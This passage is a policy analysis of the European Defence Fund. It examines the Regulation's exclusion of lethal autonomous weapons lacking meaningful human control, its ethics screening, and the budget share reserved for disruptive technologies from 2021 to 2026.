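The exclusion probably applies to research as well as development actions, because Article 10 is in the part of the Regulation that covers both. Parliament and the Council amended the Regulation in 2024 and 2025 but left this wording unchanged.

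The second exclusion still allows funding for early warning systems and "countermeasures for defensive purposes". Read narrowly, this covers work on defences against autonomous weapons, but a broader reading could also include a defensive system that itself attacks people automatically. The seabed network would count as early warning on either reading, as long as it only detects a diver and raises an alarm. It is much less clear whether an automatic weapon that attacked the diver would qualify.

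### How much human control is enough?

Article 2 of the Regulation has 24 definitions, but none for "meaningful human control" or "lethal autonomous weapon". The word "possibility" adds to the uncertainty. A weapon might have one mode in which an operator approves each strike and another in which it attacks by itself. A critic could object that such a weapon passes the test because human control is possible, even if an army never uses the first mode.

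The best reply to this objection is that the Commission can set stricter conditions in a call. The Regulation requires only that meaningful human control be possible, but in the 2025 munitions topic the Commission required the control itself and barred proposals for "fully autonomous weapon systems". This answers the objection for that topic, but not for later topics unless the Commission includes similar conditions in them.

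The wording for the 2026 vessel is less firm. The European Commission wrote that weapon engagements "should" require human intervention, but used "must" for the tasks teams have to carry out. The text is also inconsistent. Its definition of autonomy allows a human on the loop for the vessel's self-protection weapons, but a later requirement calls for a human in the loop for weapon engagements, with no exception for self-protection. The Commission may have wanted to allow a faster response to an incoming missile, but it does not explain the difference in the text.

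Even a firm requirement for human control is hard to apply without a definition of that control. The munitions topic also called for less than one operator per shot, swarms that could overwhelm air defences, and operation under heavy jamming. If one person supervises ten munitions and has a few seconds for each target, approval may become a formality. If jamming cuts the link, the operator cannot approve or stop an attack.

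The current wording leaves applicants unsure what they have to build. Its supporters could reasonably defend this flexibility by arguing that a fixed definition would soon be out of date and that experts can judge each design on its merits. Without changing the law, the Commission could reduce the uncertainty by asking each team what the operator will know about a target, how long the operator will have to decide, and what the weapon will do if it loses contact.

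### How the ethics screening works

Article 7 of the European Parliament and Council Regulation separately requires each consortium to assess the ethical issues in its own proposal. The Commission then screens the proposal before signing a grant agreement, with help from independent experts, who should include some with recognised expertise in defence ethics. If the screening reveals serious issues, the Commission can order a fuller assessment.

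The Commission must reject a proposal that it considers ethically unacceptable. It can approve a sensitive project with conditions, which become part of the grant agreement. Participants must obtain any approvals they need from ethics committees or data protection authorities before the relevant work begins.

The screening covers more than weapons. The 2025 topic on medical evacuation included AI that decides which wounded soldiers need help first. A mistake could be fatal, but Article 10(6) does not apply because the system is not a weapon. The European Commission asked teams to consider the ethics of such decisions and who would be responsible for them.

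The ethics procedure starts with a self-assessment, in which applicants have a reason to play down problems that could lose them the grant. The independent experts partly offset this, but they rely on the proposal for much of their information. The Regulation requires the Commission to make the ethics procedures as transparent as possible and to cover them in the fund's interim evaluation. That evaluation could usefully include the number of proposals rejected or changed on ethical grounds.

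### The swarm challenge as a test case

The threat list for the 2026 swarm challenge includes snipers and, under "ground warfare assets", dismounted soldiers, so the robots and drones will look for people as well as mines and vehicles. But the two scored tasks are limited to identifying threats and placing them on a map. The European Commission has not asked for a weapon or an automatic attack, so the challenge seems to fall clearly outside the exclusion in Article 10(6).

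The software's task is closer to selecting targets than the word "classification" suggests. The software should also rank threats by priority, and it may propose actions for an operator to approve. The Commission wants soldiers to be able to avoid or "neutralise" the threats, and they could use a sniper's position on a map for either purpose.

A good score would not show that the software was fit to choose targets for a weapon, because the preliminary threat list has no entry for civilians or for soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. A system could recognise every soldier in the test area and be unable to tell which ones an army may lawfully attack.

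### Weapons that attack only equipment

An autonomous weapon that destroys empty drones or sea mines does not strike humans, so the second exclusion does not apply. The fund could support it even without human control over each attack, provided the weapon was legal under international law and passed the ethics screening.

A tank or a warship is a harder case because there are usually people inside. The Regulation does not settle whether "strikes against humans" means only attacks aimed at people or also attacks that will predictably kill them. A weapon programmed to recognise only tanks might be eligible under the first reading, but would need the possibility of human control under the second. The second reading fits better with the word "lethal", and it avoids the odd result that soldiers would lose the rule's protection by climbing into a vehicle.

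The 2025 munitions topic largely avoided the problem. Its short-range weapons were for infantry and vehicle targets, and its longer-range ones were for "soft and armoured targets". The European Commission required meaningful human control over all of them.

### Components that later become part of a weapon

Navigation software, image recognition models and low-power chips are not weapons by themselves, so a project to develop one would normally be eligible, even if an arms company could later use the result in an autonomous weapon. The project might not be eligible if the proposal included plans to build the component into a prohibited weapon, because the Commission could then treat the project as part of that weapon's development.

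The fund has limited control over the technology after a project ends. Under the European Parliament and Council Regulation, the companies and institutes that produce research results own them, and the EU does not own the products of development actions. The owner must notify the Commission before transferring ownership to a country outside the fund, and may have to repay the grant if the transfer harms EU security interests. Member states keep control of their arms export policies. None of these rules requires weapons later built with the technology to remain under human control.

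A wider ban on components would also block valuable work, since the same navigation software can guide a munition or an ambulance drone. But the present rule's effect depends heavily on who pays to develop the finished weapon. Article 10(6) applies to any new proposal asking the fund to support it, but only national and international law can stop a company that uses its own money or a national defence budget.

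## Disruptive technologies and their reserved share of the budget

The law reserves 4–8% of the fund's seven-year budget for disruptive technologies, while digital transformation and uncrewed systems have no guaranteed share. It also exempts disruptive technologies from some of the usual rules, which makes it easier for a small team to apply with a risky idea.

### "Disruptive", "innovative" and "digital"

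Article 2(13) of *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* defines a disruptive technology for defence as "an enhanced or completely new technology that brings about a radical change". One example in the definition is a technology that replaces existing ones or makes them obsolete. The word "enhanced" means an old technology can qualify if it becomes much better.

Disruption depends on a technology's effect, while innovation depends on its novelty. Article 12 covers them in separate award criteria. Under the first criterion, applicants can show potential for disruption through significant advantages over existing defence products. Under the second, they can show innovation through a novel concept or by bringing a technology into defence for the first time. A new battery for soldiers' radios could be innovative without changing how anyone fights. Small drones have changed the fighting in Ukraine, although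 they are built largely from ordinary commercial parts, few of which were new.

"Digital" describes the kind of technology, so an AI system can be digital, innovative and disruptive at once. The European Commission's multiannual perspective of December 2025 assigns core AI technologies to the digital transformation category. The disruptive category covers the use of AI, quantum technologies and similar fields for a specific military capability, as well as emerging weapons such as lasers. The boundary is not strict, since the perspective assigns quantum sensing to the sensors category, but the 2021 topic on quantum sensors was in the disruptive one.

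### Two exemptions

Article 10(5) exempts disruptive technologies from the usual rule of three organisations from three countries, and apparently allows even a single applicant. The European Commission was more cautious in 2021, when its calls for disruptive technologies required two independent organisations from two countries.

Article 24(3) contains the other exemption. Ordinary topics must fall within one of three broad fields:

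- preparation, protection, deployment and sustainability;
- information, command and cyber defence;
- engagement and effectors, which includes weapons.

Disruptive topics do not have to fit any of the three. This probably makes little difference, because it is hard to think of a military technology that falls outside all of them. From 2022, the European Commission also listed the disruptive category as covering all three.

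### How much money the law reserves

Article 4(4) sets the share as a percentage of the whole budget for 2021–2027, so the Commission can go below 4% in one year and make up for it in another. The amounts depend on which of the fund's three budget figures is the base:

| Base | 4% | 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Original legal budget, €7.953 billion | €318 million | €636 million |
| Current legal budget, €9.453 billion | €378 million | €756 million |
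| Likely actual spending, about €7.3 billion | €292 million | €584 million |

The current legal budget is the one that counts. The STEP increase alone raised the minimum for disruptive technologies by €60 million.

### The account from 2021 to 2026

The table shows the funding for disruptive technologies in each round, excluding the separate calls for small firms. The last column gives that funding as a share of the round's total, using awards where the table lists them and planned budgets elsewhere.

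| Year | Topics | Amount | Share of the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Quantum sensing, non-line-of-sight optics, over-the-horizon radar, additive manufacturing; open call | €70 million planned, €64.5 million apparently awarded | 5.5% |
| 2022 | Adaptive camouflage, electromagnetic artillery; non-thematic topic | €40 million planned | 4.3% |
| 2023 | Laser weapons; non-thematic topic | €41 million planned | 3.5% |
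| 2024 | Quantum technologies; non-thematic topic | €45 million awarded | 4.9% |
| 2025 | One call for disruptive technologies | about €43 million planned | 4% |
| 2026 | Over-the-horizon sensing; non-thematic topic | €57 million planned | 5.7% |

The Commission's own percentages are sometimes higher because it divided by a smaller total. In the 2021 programme, it gave the share as 7.53%, which is €70 million divided by that year's €930.3 million, without the €290 million advance from 2022 funds. In the 2023 programme, it gave 5.4% because it compared the €41 million only with the grants in the main financing decision. The share of the full €1.179 billion for that round was 3.5%.

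In the 2022 programme, one line of the budget annex gives €50 million for disruptive technologies, but the three topics add up to €40 million, which is the figure the European Commission used elsewhere in the same document.

The 2024 figure comes from the European Office of Cyprus, which reported that nine disruptive projects would share €45 million. The non-thematic topic had a budget of €16 million, according to DevelopmentAid's *Non-thematic research actions targeting disruptive technologies for defence* (2024). If the Commission kept to that budget, the quantum topic received about €29 million.

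For 2025, Agence Europe's *European defence funds* gives only a percentage. Four per cent of the €1.065 billion programme is about €43 million.

The European Commission's press release *Defence Industry* (2021) gives a larger figure for 2021, "more than €120 million", but this covers both disruptive technologies and open calls for SMEs. The total is €123.5 million, made up of €60 million for the four named topics, €10 million for the open disruptive call and €53.5 million for SMEs. Only the first two amounts, €70 million together, count as disruptive in the work programme.

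### Is the fund on course for the minimum?

Funding for disruptive technologies across the six rounds totals about €290 million using the 2021 awards, or €296 million using the 2021 plan. Article 4(4) mentions both calls and awards, so either method seems defensible. The result is about 4.6% of all the money in the six rounds, which is within the range.

Under the current legal budget, the fund is still €82–88 million short of its minimum for disruptive technologies. To close the gap, the 2027 programme would have to give disruptive technologies 8–9% of its budget, assuming it is worth about €1 billion. If it gave them €57 million, as in 2026, the total would reach around €350 million, which would meet the original minimum of €318 million but miss the current one by €25–31 million.

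Most of the difficulty comes from the gap between the legal budget and likely spending, so a shortfall would not mean that the Commission had neglected disruptive technologies. It would still be awkward, because the law applies the percentage to the whole legal budget, including money that never reaches a work programme.

### What the Commission has called disruptive

None of the four named topics of 2021 was mainly about AI. The European Commission wanted quantum sensors that could help forces navigate, keep time or find targets. The optics topic was about seeing objects hidden from direct view, and AI was one possible way to reconstruct the image. The radar topic covered over-the-horizon systems, which detect targets beyond the curve of the Earth by bouncing radio waves off the upper atmosphere or sending them along the surface. The fourth topic was additive manufacturing, or 3D printing,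 of parts from advanced materials for uses such as armour, propulsion and ammunition.

In 2022 the European Commission offered €15 million each for camouflage that adapts to its surroundings and for an electromagnetic gun. The gun, often called a railgun, fires projectiles at hypersonic speed. Both topics were meant to complement work begun under the PADR, the fund's predecessor for research.

The 2023 laser topic, worth €25 million, also continued earlier research. It led to TALOS-TWO, the successor to a PADR project. The European Commission has since described weapons that use radio waves to disable electronics. They can hit several targets at once and need less accuracy than a gun, which could make them useful against swarms of drones. But their beam cannot be as narrow as a laser's, so friendly electronics nearby may be at risk.

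Quantum technologies came back in 2024 with at least three projects. ORQESTRA and Q-ARM cover secure communications, and SQORPION covers navigation sensors. Over-the-horizon sensing returned in 2026 as a follow-up to iFURTHER, a project from the 2021 round. The Commission marks the new topic with a D, which normally stands for a development action, so this work seems to have moved beyond research.

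Over-the-horizon radar is an odd choice for a category about radical change, because it dates from the Cold War. It can still fit the legal definition, which includes enhanced technologies, but the requirement of radical change is harder to meet. The Commission would have to show that the new network does more than extend what existing radars can do.

AI is more prominent in the Commission's description of the category than in its list of results. The multiannual perspective puts AI first among the fields of disruptive work and suggests using it to sort the growing amount of sensor data on naval vessels. But none of the five main results the Commission expects by 2027 is an AI system. Three are quantum demonstrators, and the other two are an electromagnetic gun and directed energy weapons.

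### Non-thematic calls

A team with a disruptive AI idea has had to rely mainly on the non-thematic topics, where applicants choose the subject. The European Commission's *Non-thematic research actions targeting disruptive technologies for defence* (2022) aimed to prepare "radically new future technologies of any kind". Applicants could request up to €4 million per proposal from a budget of €10 million, so the Commission could fund only two projects at that maximum.

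The 2023 budget was €16 million, with the same maximum for each project. The European Commission added eleven examples of suitable subjects, including "artificial intelligence and robotic autonomous systems", underwater communication and the recycling of uniforms. Applicants could propose another subject, but they had to justify its disruptive effect.

NEUROQUAD, a winner of the 2024 non-thematic topic, is the clearest AI example. The project combines AI, quantum computing and neurotechnology to monitor a pilot's mental state and predict changes in it. The European Commission says the aim is to improve the pilot's performance. In its account of the disruptive category, the Commission lists autonomous systems among the relevant technologies but does not name a swarm project. Swarm research has mostly had its own topics outside this category.

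### Calls for small firms

The Commission runs two other non-thematic calls, one for SMEs with research organisations and one for SMEs alone. The first funds research and the second funds development, and they have usually been larger than the whole disruptive category:

| Year | Calls for small firms | Disruptive technologies, planned |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | €53.5 million | €70 million |
| 2022 | €54.1 million | €40 million |
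| 2023 | €72 million | €41 million |
| 2025 | about €64 million | about €43 million |
| 2026 | €65 million | €57 million |

The 2025 amount is estimated from the share of around 6% reported in the European Commission's *More than €1 billion from the European Defence Fund*.

These calls had stricter conditions on who could take part. The three-country rule applied, and research organisations could receive no more than 40% of the money in the research call. The maximum grant was €4 million, but the European Commission raised it to €6 million for development projects in 2023. Winning SMEs could receive business coaching to help them reach the next stage of development or the market.

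Until 2026, the main difference in content between the small-firm calls and the disruptive technology topic was that small firms' proposals had to be innovative but did not have to be disruptive. The difference was already slight in 2023, when the Commission used the same eleven examples for both. QANCOMFIN, a 2024 project on quantum algorithms that predict how cracks spread in materials, won under the call for SMEs and research organisations, but the Commission presents it as part of its work on disruptive technologies.

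### The simplified procedures of 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2025/2653 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) provides the legal basis for simpler procedures. It replaced Article 6 of the fund's Regulation, and the Commission can now set the form of funding, the award criteria and the procedures for disruptive technologies in each work programme. The lawmakers wanted much shorter procedures "without undermining the principle of excellence" because some of these projects are very small or need support quickly.

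The change took effect on 23 December 2025, six days after the Commission adopted the 2026 programme. The Commission therefore had to amend the programme, which it did on 4 February 2026. It shortened the application for disruptive technologies, reduced the number of award criteria and reworded the calls for small firms so that they also target disruptive technologies.

Fewer criteria suit a small project with an uncertain result. A start-up with an untested idea can explain why it might work, but has little reliable information about future markets across the EU. A shorter application also takes less work to write, which matters when most proposals fail. However, it may give experts too little information to distinguish promising ideas from weak ones that are well presented.

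The time saved may be modest because the 2025 amendment left the committee procedure for award decisions unchanged. The lawmakers doubted that the EDF and other EU programmes had the scale, flexibility or speed to support high-impact defence innovation. The same regulation made critical defence technologies eligible for part of the European Innovation Council's support for growing companies. That scheme can buy shares in a company, which the EDF does not do directly.

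### Does the new wording raise the share?

If the small-firm calls were counted as disruptive, disruptive technologies would receive €122 million in 2026, or about 12% of the programme, instead of €57 million. The total since 2021 would rise to about €355–361 million, and the 2027 programme would need to add only €17–23 million to reach the legal minimum.

Article 4(4) covers calls "supporting disruptive technologies for defence", whatever category they belong to, so it can be read as allowing money from other categories to count towards the reserved share. The Commission has already counted money this way once, for the €10 million open disruptive call of 2021, which came under the heading for open calls.

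But the Commission's 2026 factsheet, which predates the amendment, lists the two amounts separately. The new wording may also have a simpler purpose. The freedom in Article 6 applies only to disruptive technologies, so the Commission probably needed the word "disruptive" to give small firms the shorter application.

If the Commission counts these calls, the share will be a weaker measure of support for radical change. A small firm's sensor upgrade could be useful and innovative without making anything obsolete. Counting only the awards that the experts judged to have disruptive potential would be more accurate and fit the legal definition better than counting whole calls by title.

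### Can officials choose disruptive topics in advance?

Disruptive technologies are easiest to recognise afterwards, which raises doubts about naming them in advance in a work programme. Officials and national representatives are likely to agree on technologies they already know. Several of the topics chosen so far support this concern, including railguns and laser weapons, which interested armed forces long before the fund existed and followed earlier EU research.

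Non-thematic calls are a good answer to the objection in principle, because officials do not need to predict the subject, but they have been too small to answer it fully. Of the €151 million planned for 2021 to 2023, €36 million (24%) was for open and non-thematic topics, and the rest was for subjects the Commission had named. The non-thematic share grew from 14% in 2021 to 39% in 2023.

In a non-thematic call, independent experts still have to predict which ideas will be disruptive when they compare the proposals. Their task is easier than the officials' because they have concrete plans in front of them, but they may prefer ideas that resemble what they know.

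Named topics have a clear advantage for expensive hardware, because governments can agree on a subject and concentrate the money on it. A team can test an algorithm or a new material for €4 million, but a railgun or a high-power laser needs much more. AI software is often cheaper to test, so the case for leaving the subject open is stronger.

Small non-thematic projects could also supply ideas for larger named topics, and the European Commission has said that it may use the results of earlier non-thematic calls this way. But the clearest follow-ups so far, on lasers and over-the-horizon sensing, continue subjects that officials had already chosen.
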